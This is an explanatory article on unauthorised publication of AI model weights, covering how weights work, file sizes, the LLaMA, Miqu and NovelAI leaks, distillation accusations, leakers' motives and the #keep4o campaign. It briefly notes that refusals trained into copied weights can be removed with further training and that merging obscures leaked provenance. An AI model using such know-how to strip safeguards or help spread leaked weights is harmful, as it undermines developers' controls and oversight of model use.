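# Unauthorised publication of proprietary AI model weights: motives, legality and consequences

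## What model weights are and what counts as unauthorised publication

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training produces and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Some developers keep the weights to themselves and sell access to the running model. Others send them to selected researchers or let anyone download them. Unauthorised publication, or a leak, means making weights available to the public without the developer's permission. Anyone who downloads them then has a working copy of the model. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts.

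### From a file of numbers to a working model

A model's weights start as random numbers. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) describes how training then gradually changes these numbers so that the model predicts outputs more correctly. A language model trains on text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. When training ends, the developer saves the weights as large arrays of numbers.

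The saved file does not contain the training data in any ordinary sense. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that weights store statistical relationships learned from the data, whereas a database stores the information itself. The distinction is not absolute, since researchers have extracted verbatim or nearly verbatim text of some copyrighted works from some models. The file also lacks the training code and everything the developer has built around the model, such as the website, the account system and the filters that check requests and answers.

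Weights do nothing until a program runs them. Running a trained model is called inference, and Henderson and Lemley call the program that does it inference software. With a language model, the software splits the user's text into tokens and converts each token into a list of numbers. It then combines those lists with the weights by multiplication and addition, layer by layer, until it has a score for every token that could come next. It picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A reply of 300 tokens takes roughly 300 rounds.

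Keeping the inference software secret does little to protect a model. Developers usually save weights in a format that many programs can read. Henderson and Lemley judge that anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite the software easily, although very small differences can decide whether the model works as expected. Some developers share the software themselves. Meta did so in February 2023 with its language model LLaMA, according to PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI*.

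Running a model does not require its developer's involvement, so anyone who has the weights file can run it on a personal machine or on rented cloud computers. NTIA, the telecommunications agency in the US Department of Commerce, points out that the developer then sees neither the data nor how the model is used. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes Nevo and colleagues, who argue that weights deserve special protection because they are the product of the computing power, prepared data and algorithmic improvements that went into training. In some cases, a person who acquires the weights can use the full model for a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.

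A copied model lacks the developer's filters, account monitoring and later updates, which stay on the developer's servers. It keeps the refusals that the developer trained into it, because they are part of the weights, but whoever holds the copy can remove them with further training.

### How large the file is

The size of the file is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes. The largest model introduced in Meta's *LLaMA* paper (2023) has 65 billion weights. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits (2 bytes), so the file would be about 130 gigabytes (GB). An ordinary external hard drive can hold several copies.

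Compression makes the file smaller still. The usual method, quantisation, rounds each weight to a number that needs fewer bits. At 8 bits the 65-billion-weight file shrinks to about 65 GB, and at 4 bits to about 32.5 GB, plus a little extra for the scaling factors that the software needs to read the rounded numbers. Rounding loses information, because 4 bits can represent only 16 different values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits, so a compressed model tends to perform somewhat worse than the original. But quantisation needs no new training data, as NTIA notes, and someone other than the developer can do it.

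The same arithmetic gives these approximate sizes for smaller and larger models:

| Number of weights | 16 bits each | 8 bits each | 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 26 GB | 13 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 65 billion | 130 GB | 65 GB | 32.5 GB |
| 1.6 trillion | 3,200 GB | 1,600 GB | 800 GB |
| 2.4 trillion | 4,800 GB | 2,400 GB | 1,200 GB |

The top row is there because size is a poor guide to ability. *LLaMA* reported that Meta's 13-billion-weight model outperformed GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than ten times larger. The two bottom rows match the sizes of two open-weight models of 2026, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and a Qwen model from Alibaba, as listed in Metavert's *Open-Weight Models*. Each uses only a small share of its weights for any one token (49 billion in V4-Pro), which reduces the arithmetic but not the file size, because the file has to hold all the weights. A few thousand gigabytes fit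 on a handful of consumer drives, so such a model is easy enough to copy, but according to Metavert few organisations can run one.

### Who has the file

Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's service, if at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes several levels of access. Google's Flamingo was open to no outside user, Midjourney's image generator works through its own application, and Anthropic's Claude 4 also accepts requests from other companies' programs. OpenAI also lets customers adjust GPT-5 to their needs. None of these developers gives outsiders the file containing the model's weights.

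Training a large model takes many teams, and many people end up with access to the weights, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. It recommends giving access only to those who need it and only for as long as they need it. Hardware adds to the exposure, because developers who serve a model to millions of users do so partly on rented processors and in shared data centres. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in use, tries to address this problem.

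In a gated release, the developer sends the weights to approved recipients under agreed terms. Recipients may be academic researchers, outside testers looking for flaws, or customers with early access. Each of them has the complete file, and the main safeguard against further sharing is their promise to follow the terms. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), giving more people access can make a leak more likely and the person responsible harder to identify. The first LLaMA models were a gated release. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) records that Meta made them available only for research and moved to a broader licence with Llama 2.

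Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Such models are usually not open source, though people often call them that. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's briefing for companies, stresses that many come with custom terms on commercial use, redistribution or the training of competing models. Somebody who breaks those terms may have a legal problem but has not leaked the weights, because the developer had already made them public.

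A closed model can be built from an open one. A company may take an open-weight model, train it further on its own data and offer the result only as a service. Publishing the altered weights without the company's permission would then be a leak, even though anyone can download the original.

### Two tests

An event counts here as unauthorised publication if it passes two tests: the weights themselves become public, and the developer did not permit it.

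A file is "public" if anyone who comes across it can take a copy without asking for approval, even if few people do. GitHub, the code-hosting company, told NTIA that even material posted openly on the internet is obscure by default, and that wide availability depends on people and platforms passing it along. A file behind an unnoticed public link has therefore leaked, though perhaps with little effect, while a file shared only among five friends has not. A chat group with thousands of members and open invitations falls between these cases, but it seems sensible to treat it as public because nobody really controls who gets the file.

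Publication is unauthorised when the person posting the weights lacks permission to publish them, even if they have permission to hold them. This may be true of a researcher who received the weights in a gated release. The definition also covers an employee who uploads the wrong file by mistake, provided the company never decided to release it, and someone who posts a model a week before its planned open release. It is meant to leave open whether any of these people broke the law, because the legal status of weights is disputed.

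The press uses the word "leak" for several kinds of event that fail the tests for unauthorised publication. One is unauthorised use of a hosted model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reported that people had used Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Such users can send requests only while their access lasts, and the developer can end it by closing the account. Another is the exposure of source code. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reported that Anthropic had accidentally released the code of its programming tool Claude Code, which exposed the software around the model but not the weights.

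Distillation is harder to separate from unauthorised publication of weights, because it can carry over much of what makes a model valuable. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. The method is common and often uncontroversial, since laboratories distil their own large models to make cheaper ones. It becomes contentious when the outputs come from a competitor's model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic later made a similar accusation against Alibaba.

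Researchers and companies sometimes describe distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, as stealing a model. Even if every accusation is right, though, the accused laboratories received Claude's answers and never had its weights. They trained a different set of numbers, which may have a different size and design and will match the original only in part. A laboratory that then publishes its distilled model is publishing its own weights, although the original developer may have a complaint about broken terms of service.

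The remaining case is theft without publication. A spy may copy a file for a government, or a thief may sell it to one buyer, and neither has a reason to share it further. The damage to the developer can be severe because a competitor can adapt the model or sell access to it at negligible extra cost, according to *CloakLM*. But the public doesn't get the weights, and there may be only one stolen copy instead of thousands. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. That finding is weak evidence about leaks, because a secret theft may never enter the public record, and a person who posts a file received under a gated release need not have stolen it.

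### Four roles in a leak

A leak usually involves several people, who can differ greatly in what they knew and what they caused. The taker moves the file beyond where the developer allowed it, whether by breaking into a server, copying it at work or passing on an approved copy. The first publisher is the first person to make it public. A mirror host then keeps another public copy available. A downloader obtains a copy for personal or business use.

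Suppose a contractor copies a model and gives it to a friend, the friend posts it on a forum, an archivist puts up a second copy in case the first disappears, and a student downloads it to try it out. The contractor broke a duty to the developer but published nothing. The friend had signed no agreement, but caused the leak by posting the model. The archivist's copy may have made little difference if ten others existed, or a lot if the first was about to disappear. The student may not know that the developer objected.

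One person can also fill several roles, sometimes without noticing. Torrent users fetch pieces of a file from one another, and the same program normally passes on the pieces it already has, so a downloader helps to host the file. A large model-hosting company such as Hugging Face may likewise be storing a mirror that a user uploaded and no employee has looked at.

### Why nobody can undo it

A digital copy of a model's weights works as well as the original and has no link back to the developer. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer has no list of who they are and cannot disable their copies. Deleting the first upload leaves those copies in place, and a single one is enough for the weights to spread again. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, treat this as a basic property of open-weight models. It applies equally to leaked models, because the copies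 work the same way whether or not the developer authorised their release.

Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Motivated people can still get the model if somebody has kept a copy or posted it elsewhere. Torrents are especially hard to stop because no central server holds the file. The French company Mistral AI deliberately released its Mixtral 8x7B model by torrent, and NTIA cites this as an example of distribution outside the big platforms.

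Leaked weights are as difficult to repair as they are to recall. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can fix it for all users at once. After a leak, the developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and anyone who wants the flaw will keep the old file. By then, other people may also have compressed the weights or trained them further, creating derivative models that the developer has never seen. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says researchers should develop tools for tracing harmful models in circulation, on the ground that prevention alone cannot be relied on once weights are public.

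NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, and counts this among the factors that determine how well legal demands for removal work. A 13-billion-weight model compressed to 6.5 GB can run on a laptop, where no one is likely to find it. A leaked model of 2.4 trillion weights would also be impossible to recall, but most people who wanted to use it would have to rent machines from a company that could refuse them.

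## How weights have become public: the recorded cases

Most of the known leaks began with someone who had permission to hold the weights. Meta's LLaMA (2023) and a Mistral model nicknamed Miqu (2024) became public through outsiders the developer had approved. The main exception is NovelAI's image model (2022), which intruders took from the company's server. In several smaller cases, people published a model days or weeks before its developer planned to.

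### LLaMA (2023)

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023. Anyone could download the software for running the model, but Meta gave out the weights only on application. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta considered requests case by case from academic researchers, industry laboratories and people in government and civil society, and that its licence prohibited commercial use. Applicants filled in an online form, and Meta sent a download link to those it approved.

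About a week later, a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, a forum where most people post anonymously. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) dates the post to a Thursday, which would be March 2. The Verge gave March 3, according to a copy of its report, *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*, that vtqhtr413 posted on a forum. People in the 4chan thread were comparing chatbots for role-playing. Someone soon proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page, beside the application form, to "save bandwidth".

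The main source for what happened next is Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posted the text of an interview with The Verge on GitHub under the name shawwn. Presser had started downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours, and found a working download link in one of the files that had already arrived. Presser concluded that Meta had sent this link to the leaker, who had then included it in the torrent by accident. The link delivered the files directly from Meta's server at 220 megabytes a second. At that speed, all four LLaMA models, which total about 235 GB at 16 bits per weight, would take roughly 18 minutes to download. Presser was trying out the model within about half an hour, and told everyone about the link.

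Meta closed it within two hours. At about 2 a.m. his time, Presser began setting up a mirror to replace it, which was ready 90 minutes later. Storage companies usually charge for every gigabyte downloaded from their servers, which can cost thousands of dollars for a popular model, but Presser knew of one that did not. The announcement drew more than 140,000 views, and Presser assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the model, though he gave no download count.

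Closing the link gained Meta very little time, because the torrent was still running and anyone who had used the link in those two hours might already have the complete set. One of these people restored fast downloads the same night.

The forgotten link may also have identified the person who leaked the model. Presser guessed that Meta generated a separate link for each approved applicant and could look up the leaked one in its records. He doubted that a Meta employee was responsible. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* describes how each additional recipient makes a leak harder to trace. If Presser guessed right, individual links partly solve this problem, but only if the person who leaks the file leaves the link in it.

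Many early downloaders were disappointed with LLaMA's answers. Presser blamed the settings in Meta's sample code, which made the choice of each next token too random and did nothing to discourage repetition. After changing them, he judged the model close to the largest version of GPT-3. His test was informal and relied heavily on *Star Trek* questions, but Meta's published benchmark results also supported his judgement. Outsiders had got better results from the leaked files within days, without Meta's help.

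Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It also sent takedown notices. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) repeated Vice's description of the event as the first leak of a major technology company's proprietary model. A model from NovelAI, a smaller company, had leaked five months earlier.

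It is hard to say how many of the models later trained from LLaMA depended on the leak. Academic groups could get the weights directly from Meta, and Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a version trained to follow instructions, in the same month as the leak. Hobbyists with no chance of approval probably used the leaked copy. But the resulting models look alike because both groups started from the same weights.

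### Miqu (2024)

Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model with 70 billion weights to Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b. An anonymous user posted a link to it on 4chan the same day, and VentureBeat thought the two users might be the same person.

The upload did not name a developer, so users looked for clues. According to its page, the model took prompts in the same format as Mistral's. It also came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. Some people guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, others suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model, because the company had recently released Mixtral by torrent.

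A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the model's origin, writing that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had built the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 so that the company could quickly start working with a few customers. It had finished the main training on the day it released its first open model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, so the leaked model was about four months old.

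A watermark is a hidden mark that lets a developer recognise a copy of its model or text that the model produced. Mensch did not explain which kind Mistral had used, or whether the company had used it to identify the customer. His statement is good evidence of where the file came from, but he did not name the customer or the employee. The employee may have given the file to someone else, who then posted it as Miqu Dev.

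Another user quickly converted the compressed weights to an unquantised version, which Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, pointed to in comments quoted by VentureBeat. Such a conversion stores the rounded weights in a larger format. It cannot recover the detail lost in rounding, but ordinary training software can work with the result more easily, and Labonne expected people to train improved versions soon. Mistral left the original upload in place, and Mensch commented on the page that the poster "might consider attribution".

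Miqu was a private model that Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2, an open-weight model. Anyone who accepted Meta's terms could already get Llama 2, so the leak added only Mistral's retraining. The Decoder reported that in early tests by users, Miqu, though old and compressed, mostly matched or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had openly released.

### NovelAI (2022)

Anlatan, a US company, runs NovelAI, a subscription service that started with AI-written stories in 2021. On October 3, 2022, it added an image generator. Anlatan had built the generator by further training Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, on anime pictures. It kept the altered weights private and charged $10 to $25 a month.

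NovelAI's model stayed private for three days. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) reports that hackers attacked NovelAI's server on October 6 and published the model with its training code. Anyone could download the files by torrent and make images at home without paying. Anlatan had not given the weights to outside users, so this leak, unlike those of LLaMA and Miqu, did not require a careless or disloyal recipient.

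The files spread furthest in China, a market NovelAI had hardly reached. Zhang and colleagues write that the country had no image generator of its own at the time and that policy, language and payment restrictions kept people from using foreign services. The leaked model avoided all these obstacles except language, and users on Chinese social media shared it along with tutorials.

To measure the effect, the researchers collected 197,068 orders from a large Chinese platform where customers commission artists. They compared orders for anime character drawings with orders for wallpapers, before and after the leak. NovelAI's model could draw only anime, so they used the wallpaper market to estimate what would have happened without the leak. They report that the average price of anime drawings fell by 64%, while the number of orders rose by 121% and revenue by 56%.

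Those three figures seem most likely to be changes in natural logarithms, where the changes in price and orders add up to the change in revenue (−0.64 + 1.21 = 0.57). That would mean the average price fell by about 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by about 75%. As ordinary percentages the figures are inconsistent, because a 121% rise in orders and a 64% fall in the average price would reduce revenue by about 20%. Some of the change may be due to other models, because Stable Diffusion had been free to download since August. Still, a shift of this size in a distant market within five months suggests that a great many people were using the leaked weights or something made from them.

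Mirrors were still turning up on GitHub nearly eight weeks after the intrusion. In a takedown notice of November 30, Anlatan (2022) complained about a user who was offering some of the company's server code and links to the leaked software. It was the second time Anlatan had caught this user distributing its model and code. The notice also lists 23 forks, which are copies of the project made by other users. Anlatan had to list each fork separately, although a user can create one with a few clicks.

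Meanwhile, hobbyists were turning the weights into new models. According to Aituts, a guide to image generation, somebody trained the leaked model further to make Anything V3, which became very popular. The makers of a later series, OrangeMix, usually merged Anything V3 with NovelAI's model and other anime models. Aituts is not a strong source for who made which model, but its general account matches what model makers wrote at the time.

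Merging makes a leaked model particularly hard to trace. The simplest method takes two models of the same design and averages each pair of corresponding weights:

merged weight = *a* × (weight from the first model) + (1 − *a*) × (weight from the second)

Here *a* is the share given to the first model. Suppose someone merges the leaked model half and half with another, and a second person merges the result half and half with a third. The leaked weights now have a one-quarter share in every number in the file. There is no separate part to cut out, and further training blurs the shares as well.

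People who merge models can lose track of whether they have included leaked weights. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, a user asked where an image model came from, to avoid building on the leak by accident. The model's maker answered that the leaked weights were not the base but might have come in through a merge. The maker had forgotten which models went into it, and promised to use only models from outside the "leaked" category next time, but did not want to redo the current one because of the expense.

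NovelAI eventually published the weights of its oldest anime model itself, for research and personal use. This gave later users an authorised copy of what is probably the same model, or a close relative, but did not clarify the ancestry of the merges already in circulation.

### Early releases and withdrawn models

Some leaks only brought a planned release forward. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records reports that Stable Diffusion leaked on 4chan before its official release on August 22, 2022, and that users were making pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. The database dates the incident to August 17.

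Something similar happened a year later with SDXL 0.9, a larger image model from the same developer. Stability AI offered it under a research-only licence to researchers who applied with an academic email address, and said a full open release would follow in about mid-July 2023. Copies were circulating outside this process by early July, and the company released version 1.0 on July 26.

Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, appeared on 4chan on July 22, 2024, the day before its release, according to CCStartup. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta's Newest LLM* gives the download size as about 764 GB. This is plausible, since 405 billion weights at 16 bits each take up 810 GB, or about 754 in the binary gigabytes that many programs display. A copy had also been briefly visible on Hugging Face, apparently because its owner was too slow to make the page private.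 It is unclear who the owner was or whether the 4chan files came from that copy.

In August 2025, a few days before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss on August 5, users noticed what looked like pages for it on Hugging Face. They mainly shared names and configuration details. A configuration file gives a model's dimensions, such as the number of layers, but nobody can run the model from that file alone. Without evidence that people also obtained the weights, this counts as an early sighting rather than a leak.

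Microsoft published two models itself and then changed its mind. Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and withdrew it about a day later, explaining that they had missed a required test for toxic output. In September 2025 Microsoft took down the code for its speech generator VibeVoice after finding that people had used it in ways it had not intended. Users put copies of both models back online, which shows that even a day of public access can be long enough for copies to survive. These re-uploads are not leaks in the sense used here, because Microsoft had authorised the original publication under permissive licences.

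### From one holder to many copies

The following cases involve weights that people published, or reportedly published, without the developer's permission.

| Model | How it was held | Who let it out | How it spread | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion (August 2022) | Gated release before a planned open one | Unknown | Reportedly 4chan | Released it openly within days |
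| NovelAI image model (October 2022) | Closed model, sold by subscription | Hackers | Torrent, Chinese social media, GitHub projects, merged models | Sent takedown notices; later published its oldest anime model |
| LLaMA (March 2023) | Gated release for research | Apparently an approved recipient | 4chan torrent, Meta's own link, Presser's mirror | Closed the link, sent takedown notices, kept sharing models with researchers |
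| SDXL 0.9 (July 2023) | Gated release for research | Unknown | Copies outside the application process | Released version 1.0 openly that month |
| Miqu (January 2024) | Early access for selected customers | A customer's employee | Hugging Face, 4chan, an unquantised version | Confirmed the leak and left the upload in place |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Private until a planned open release | Unknown | 4chan, briefly Hugging Face | Released it openly the next day |

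The LLaMA and Miqu weights became public in much the same way. The developer gave the file to an approved outsider, it appeared on a public page, other people mirrored or converted it, and derivative models followed. NovelAI's weights spread in the same way, except that an intruder took them. How the first copy got out made little difference to later users.

Different people were involved at each stage, and most had no connection to the developer. Whoever posted the LLaMA torrent had presumably accepted Meta's terms. Presser had received nothing from Meta and signed nothing, yet he did more than the original poster to make the model easy to get. The user who converted Miqu and the hobbyists who merged NovelAI's weights were even further removed from the developers. A developer can question its recipients or cut off their access, but it has no such leverage over people who get involved later.

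Two kinds of website recur in these cases. 4chan provided an audience, which matters most for a new file because people have to know about it before they can copy it. Hugging Face, GitHub and ordinary cloud storage provided convenient downloads. These hosts can remove files on request, and Vice reported that Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload LLaMA's weights, but by then the torrent had been available for days.

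How quickly each leak spread depended less on technical skill than on how much people wanted the model. LLaMA had a fast mirror within hours of Meta closing the link. Miqu was uploaded without explanation, and a converted version appeared within a few days, before anyone had confirmed what the model was. A leaked model that interested nobody might never have had a mirror, and would probably be missing from this table. The known cases therefore probably make leaks seem to spread more reliably than they do.

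The recorded cases are too few to show a trend. The latest clear one dates from July 2024. The gap since then could be chance, or it could mean that developers have become more careful or that people have less reason to share leaked models now that good open-weight ones are plentiful.

### Leading closed models

As of early December 2026, there is no public confirmation that anyone has published the weights of a leading closed model, such as the main versions of GPT, Claude or Gemini. Meta had sent LLaMA, a strong research model, to outside researchers before it leaked. Miqu was an old model by the time it leaked, and NovelAI's leaked model was a specialised image generator.

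The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a broader finding of no confirmed thefts, covering model weights of any kind. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the NovelAI case, in which Zhang and colleagues describe an attack on the server and Anlatan referred in its own notice to leaked proprietary software. The finding makes more sense if it is about leading general-purpose models, the report's main subject.

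Publication is easier to rule out than secret theft, because a public copy of a leading model would attract thousands of users, who could compare its answers with those of the official service. Within days of Miqu's appearance, users suspected it was a Mistral model, although the upload named no developer and mentioned Mistral only in describing the prompt format. A very large model would take longer to check because few people could run it, but cloud companies and research groups have the necessary machines.

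Accidents and intrusions have also exposed valuable files other than weights at closed developers. After Claude Code's source code was accidentally released in March 2026, a cybersecurity professional told Fortune (2026) that technically skilled people could extract further internal information from it. In 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*, a hacker who had broken into the music company Suno described obtaining source code, customer records and information about training data. Weights are much larger than source code, though, and a developer can protect them separately, for instance by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold them.

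Reports disagree on how well the leading companies protect their weights. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic that used a five-level scale from RAND, a US research institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says the reviews placed both companies "at or just below" level 3, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) says both were below it. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government. For publication, though, the more relevant threats are criminals, activists and insiders, and the difference between level 3 and just below it could matter a good deal against them.

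## Why people publish weights they were not given to share

Few of the people who have leaked a model have explained why. The fullest account comes from Shawn Presser, who mirrored LLaMA after somebody else had leaked it. He cited curiosity, the fun of pulling it off and a belief that the public would benefit. For almost everyone else, the motive is a guess based on where they posted, what they wrote beside the file and whether they asked for anything in return.

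### What anonymous publishers left behind

The press reported no explanation from the user who posted LLaMA on 4chan. The closest thing to one is a proposal to add the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* interpreted it as mockery of the application process. A second proposal followed with a torrent of a different set of weights, according to Tech Newsday. The 4chan user may not have made either proposal. 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked* attributes one to the leaker, but anyone with a GitHub account could have submitted it.

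The hackers who took NovelAI's image model seem to have left no explanation. The only explanation for the Miqu leak comes from Mistral, which attributed it to an "over-enthusiastic" employee of a customer. Mistral may have known more than it published, but companies also have an interest in attributing leaks to enthusiasm for their products.

The same act can fit several motives. Someone who posts a free torrent on a public forum could believe in open research, want to impress strangers or be angry at the developer. The person who took the file may also have had different reasons from the person who posted it.

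### Presser's account

Presser first wanted to try the model himself. In notes he posted on GitHub as shawwn in early March 2023, he described being curious to run the largest version and too impatient to wait until the next day for the torrent, so he looked for a faster download. He shared Meta's forgotten link so that "fellow scientists and hackers" could enjoy it before the company noticed.

When Meta closed the link, Presser at first accepted it, telling the person who had informed him that he was happy the link had helped a few people. Then, as he recalled in the interview he posted as shawwn, he realised that he "didn't have to accept defeat". He was at a party, but the idea of setting up a mirror was "too enticing", so he went down to the basement and did it. He found it "very gratifying" to think that thousands of people had then downloaded the model.

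He also argued in his notes, as a matter of principle, that individual hackers should be able to experiment with the same tools as professional researchers. His support was conditional, because he accepted that such models might become dangerous within the next ten years. His answer to whether he would want random people experimenting with nuclear weapons in their basements was "No, but we're not there yet."

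Presser's confidence came partly from GPT-2, an earlier language model whose largest version OpenAI had at first withheld for fear of misuse. Four years later, he saw no sign that it had done widespread harm. He told The Verge that the gains from this kind of technology would outweigh the harms by at least 10 to 1, and perhaps by 100 or 1,000 to 1. He offered no calculation, and the figures are best read as a measure of his optimism. He also considered misuse, such as automated calls that trick elderly people into revealing their bank details.

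The decision was also easier because determined people could already get the model from the torrent, and because he expected Meta not to sue. He thought that using somebody else's private link might be illegal, but that a lawsuit would damage Meta's reputation among researchers.

The notes date from the days of the leak and agree with the interview, so Presser's account of his own motives is fairly reliable. It is a poor guide to the motives of whoever first posted the torrent. That person could not argue that the file was already available, and had probably accepted Meta's terms to get it. People who mirror weights under their own names are also more likely to feel they have nothing to hide.

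### Belief in open access

Others agreed with Presser that the public should have the model. One commenter in *[Discussion] LLaMA leak and whistleblowing in pre-AGI era*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, doubted that LLaMA should exist but thought that, since it did, a leak was probably better than secrecy. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the wider disagreement. Supporters of open access expect free enquiry to produce more innovation and social benefit, while supporters of limited access think institutions are better placed to study models and learn to control them.

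Someone acting on this belief would probably publish a complete, working copy, charge nothing and help others use it, as Presser did. Such a person would probably also choose not to publish any model they thought too dangerous.

The belief that weights should be public explains some leaks better than others. SDXL 0.9 and Llama 3.1 405B both leaked shortly before a planned open release, so someone whose only aim was public access could have waited. Impatience, or the pleasure of being first, seems a more likely motive in these cases.

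### Status and play

The best evidence that people leak for status comes from video games, where leaks have a large and appreciative audience. Digital Trends' *2022 was the rise (and fall) of the video game leaker* describes leakers competing for "influencer status" among fans who wanted to know what companies would do next. After source code for *Grand Theft Auto V* leaked, a forum post on TechPowerUp reported that the administrator of a channel sharing it had paid tribute to Arion Kurtaj, a hacker whom a British court had just ordered to be held in a secure hospital. The report is second-hand, but it suggests that the administrator was trying to claim a place in a tradition.

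Someone who leaked weights for status would choose a famous target, hurry to be first and use a recognisable name to keep the credit. The known leaks fit the first two expectations better than the third. "Llamanon" and "Miqu Dev" look like names invented for the occasion, and neither person is known to have built a public reputation on the leak. They may have told friends, or been content to watch the reaction. The Miqu leak looks a lot like a game, since it was a mystery upload with a punning name and users spent days trying to identify the model.

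People who publish weights for fun don't need to gain a lasting reputation from it. Presser's midnight mirror was a technical puzzle that pitted him against a company, and his first attempt had just failed.

### Practical need

Many people wanted LLaMA for their work or a hobby. 80 Level reported that industry researchers and well-known enthusiasts had complained that Meta rejected them for no apparent reason. Yet a commenter in the LessWrong thread said they got the weights very quickly after writing "None" in the required field for previous publications. If both accounts are right, Meta's screening kept out some serious applicants while admitting people with no record of research. Another commenter concluded that LLaMA had leaked "by design", though carelessness would explain the easy approval equally well.

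Wanting to use a model explains why people download leaked weights much better than why someone first publishes them, since the first publisher already has the file and can use it in private. The one good reason to share it anyway is to get other people's help. Strangers may compress the model, write better software for it or train it for a purpose the publisher cares about. A publisher with this motive would choose a technical community and would probably ask for something specific. The role-playing enthusiasts in the 4chan thread make this motive plausible for LLaMA, but nothing the press quoted from the poster confirms it.

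Demand for the file also affects whether it leaks. According to the LessWrong thread, OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model that was also available on request, had not leaked. It was nearly three times the size of the largest LLaMA model, so hardly any hobbyists could have run it. Its recipients had much the same opportunity to leak it as LLaMA's recipients did, but far fewer people would have welcomed a leak.

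### Saving a model from withdrawal: the GPT-4o campaign

When a company retires a closed model, its users lose access to it and usually do not know whether the company will keep a copy. In principle, this gives a sympathetic employee a reason to publish the weights. No such leak is on record, but the campaign over OpenAI's GPT-4o shows how strongly some users feel about losing a model.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, and restored it for paying users within days after protests. It removed the model again on February 13, 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Protesters organised on X under #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of protest. About 13% described dependence on the model for work or other practical tasks,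 and about 27% described an emotional bond with it. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they reflect the feelings of committed protesters rather than those of most users.

Some of these users began asking for the weights. *Open Source GPT-4o* (Damore, 2025), a petition begun in August 2025, presents the model as assistive technology for neurodivergent people and others in distress, and asks OpenAI to let communities run it locally. Its current text dates from after the February retirement, so the original demand may have been different. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the movement demanded text-only weights for both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It argued that OpenAI should hand the models to the public if the company considered them obsolete and could no longer look after them.

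Campaigners later asked for less. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked OpenAI in July 2026 to release the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under a permissive licence, or, if it was undecided, at least to promise publicly not to delete it. In October, a campaigner using the name BlueBeba proposed "archival" open weights, without training data, training methods or internal tools, and compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. As of October, OpenAI had not answered any of these requests.

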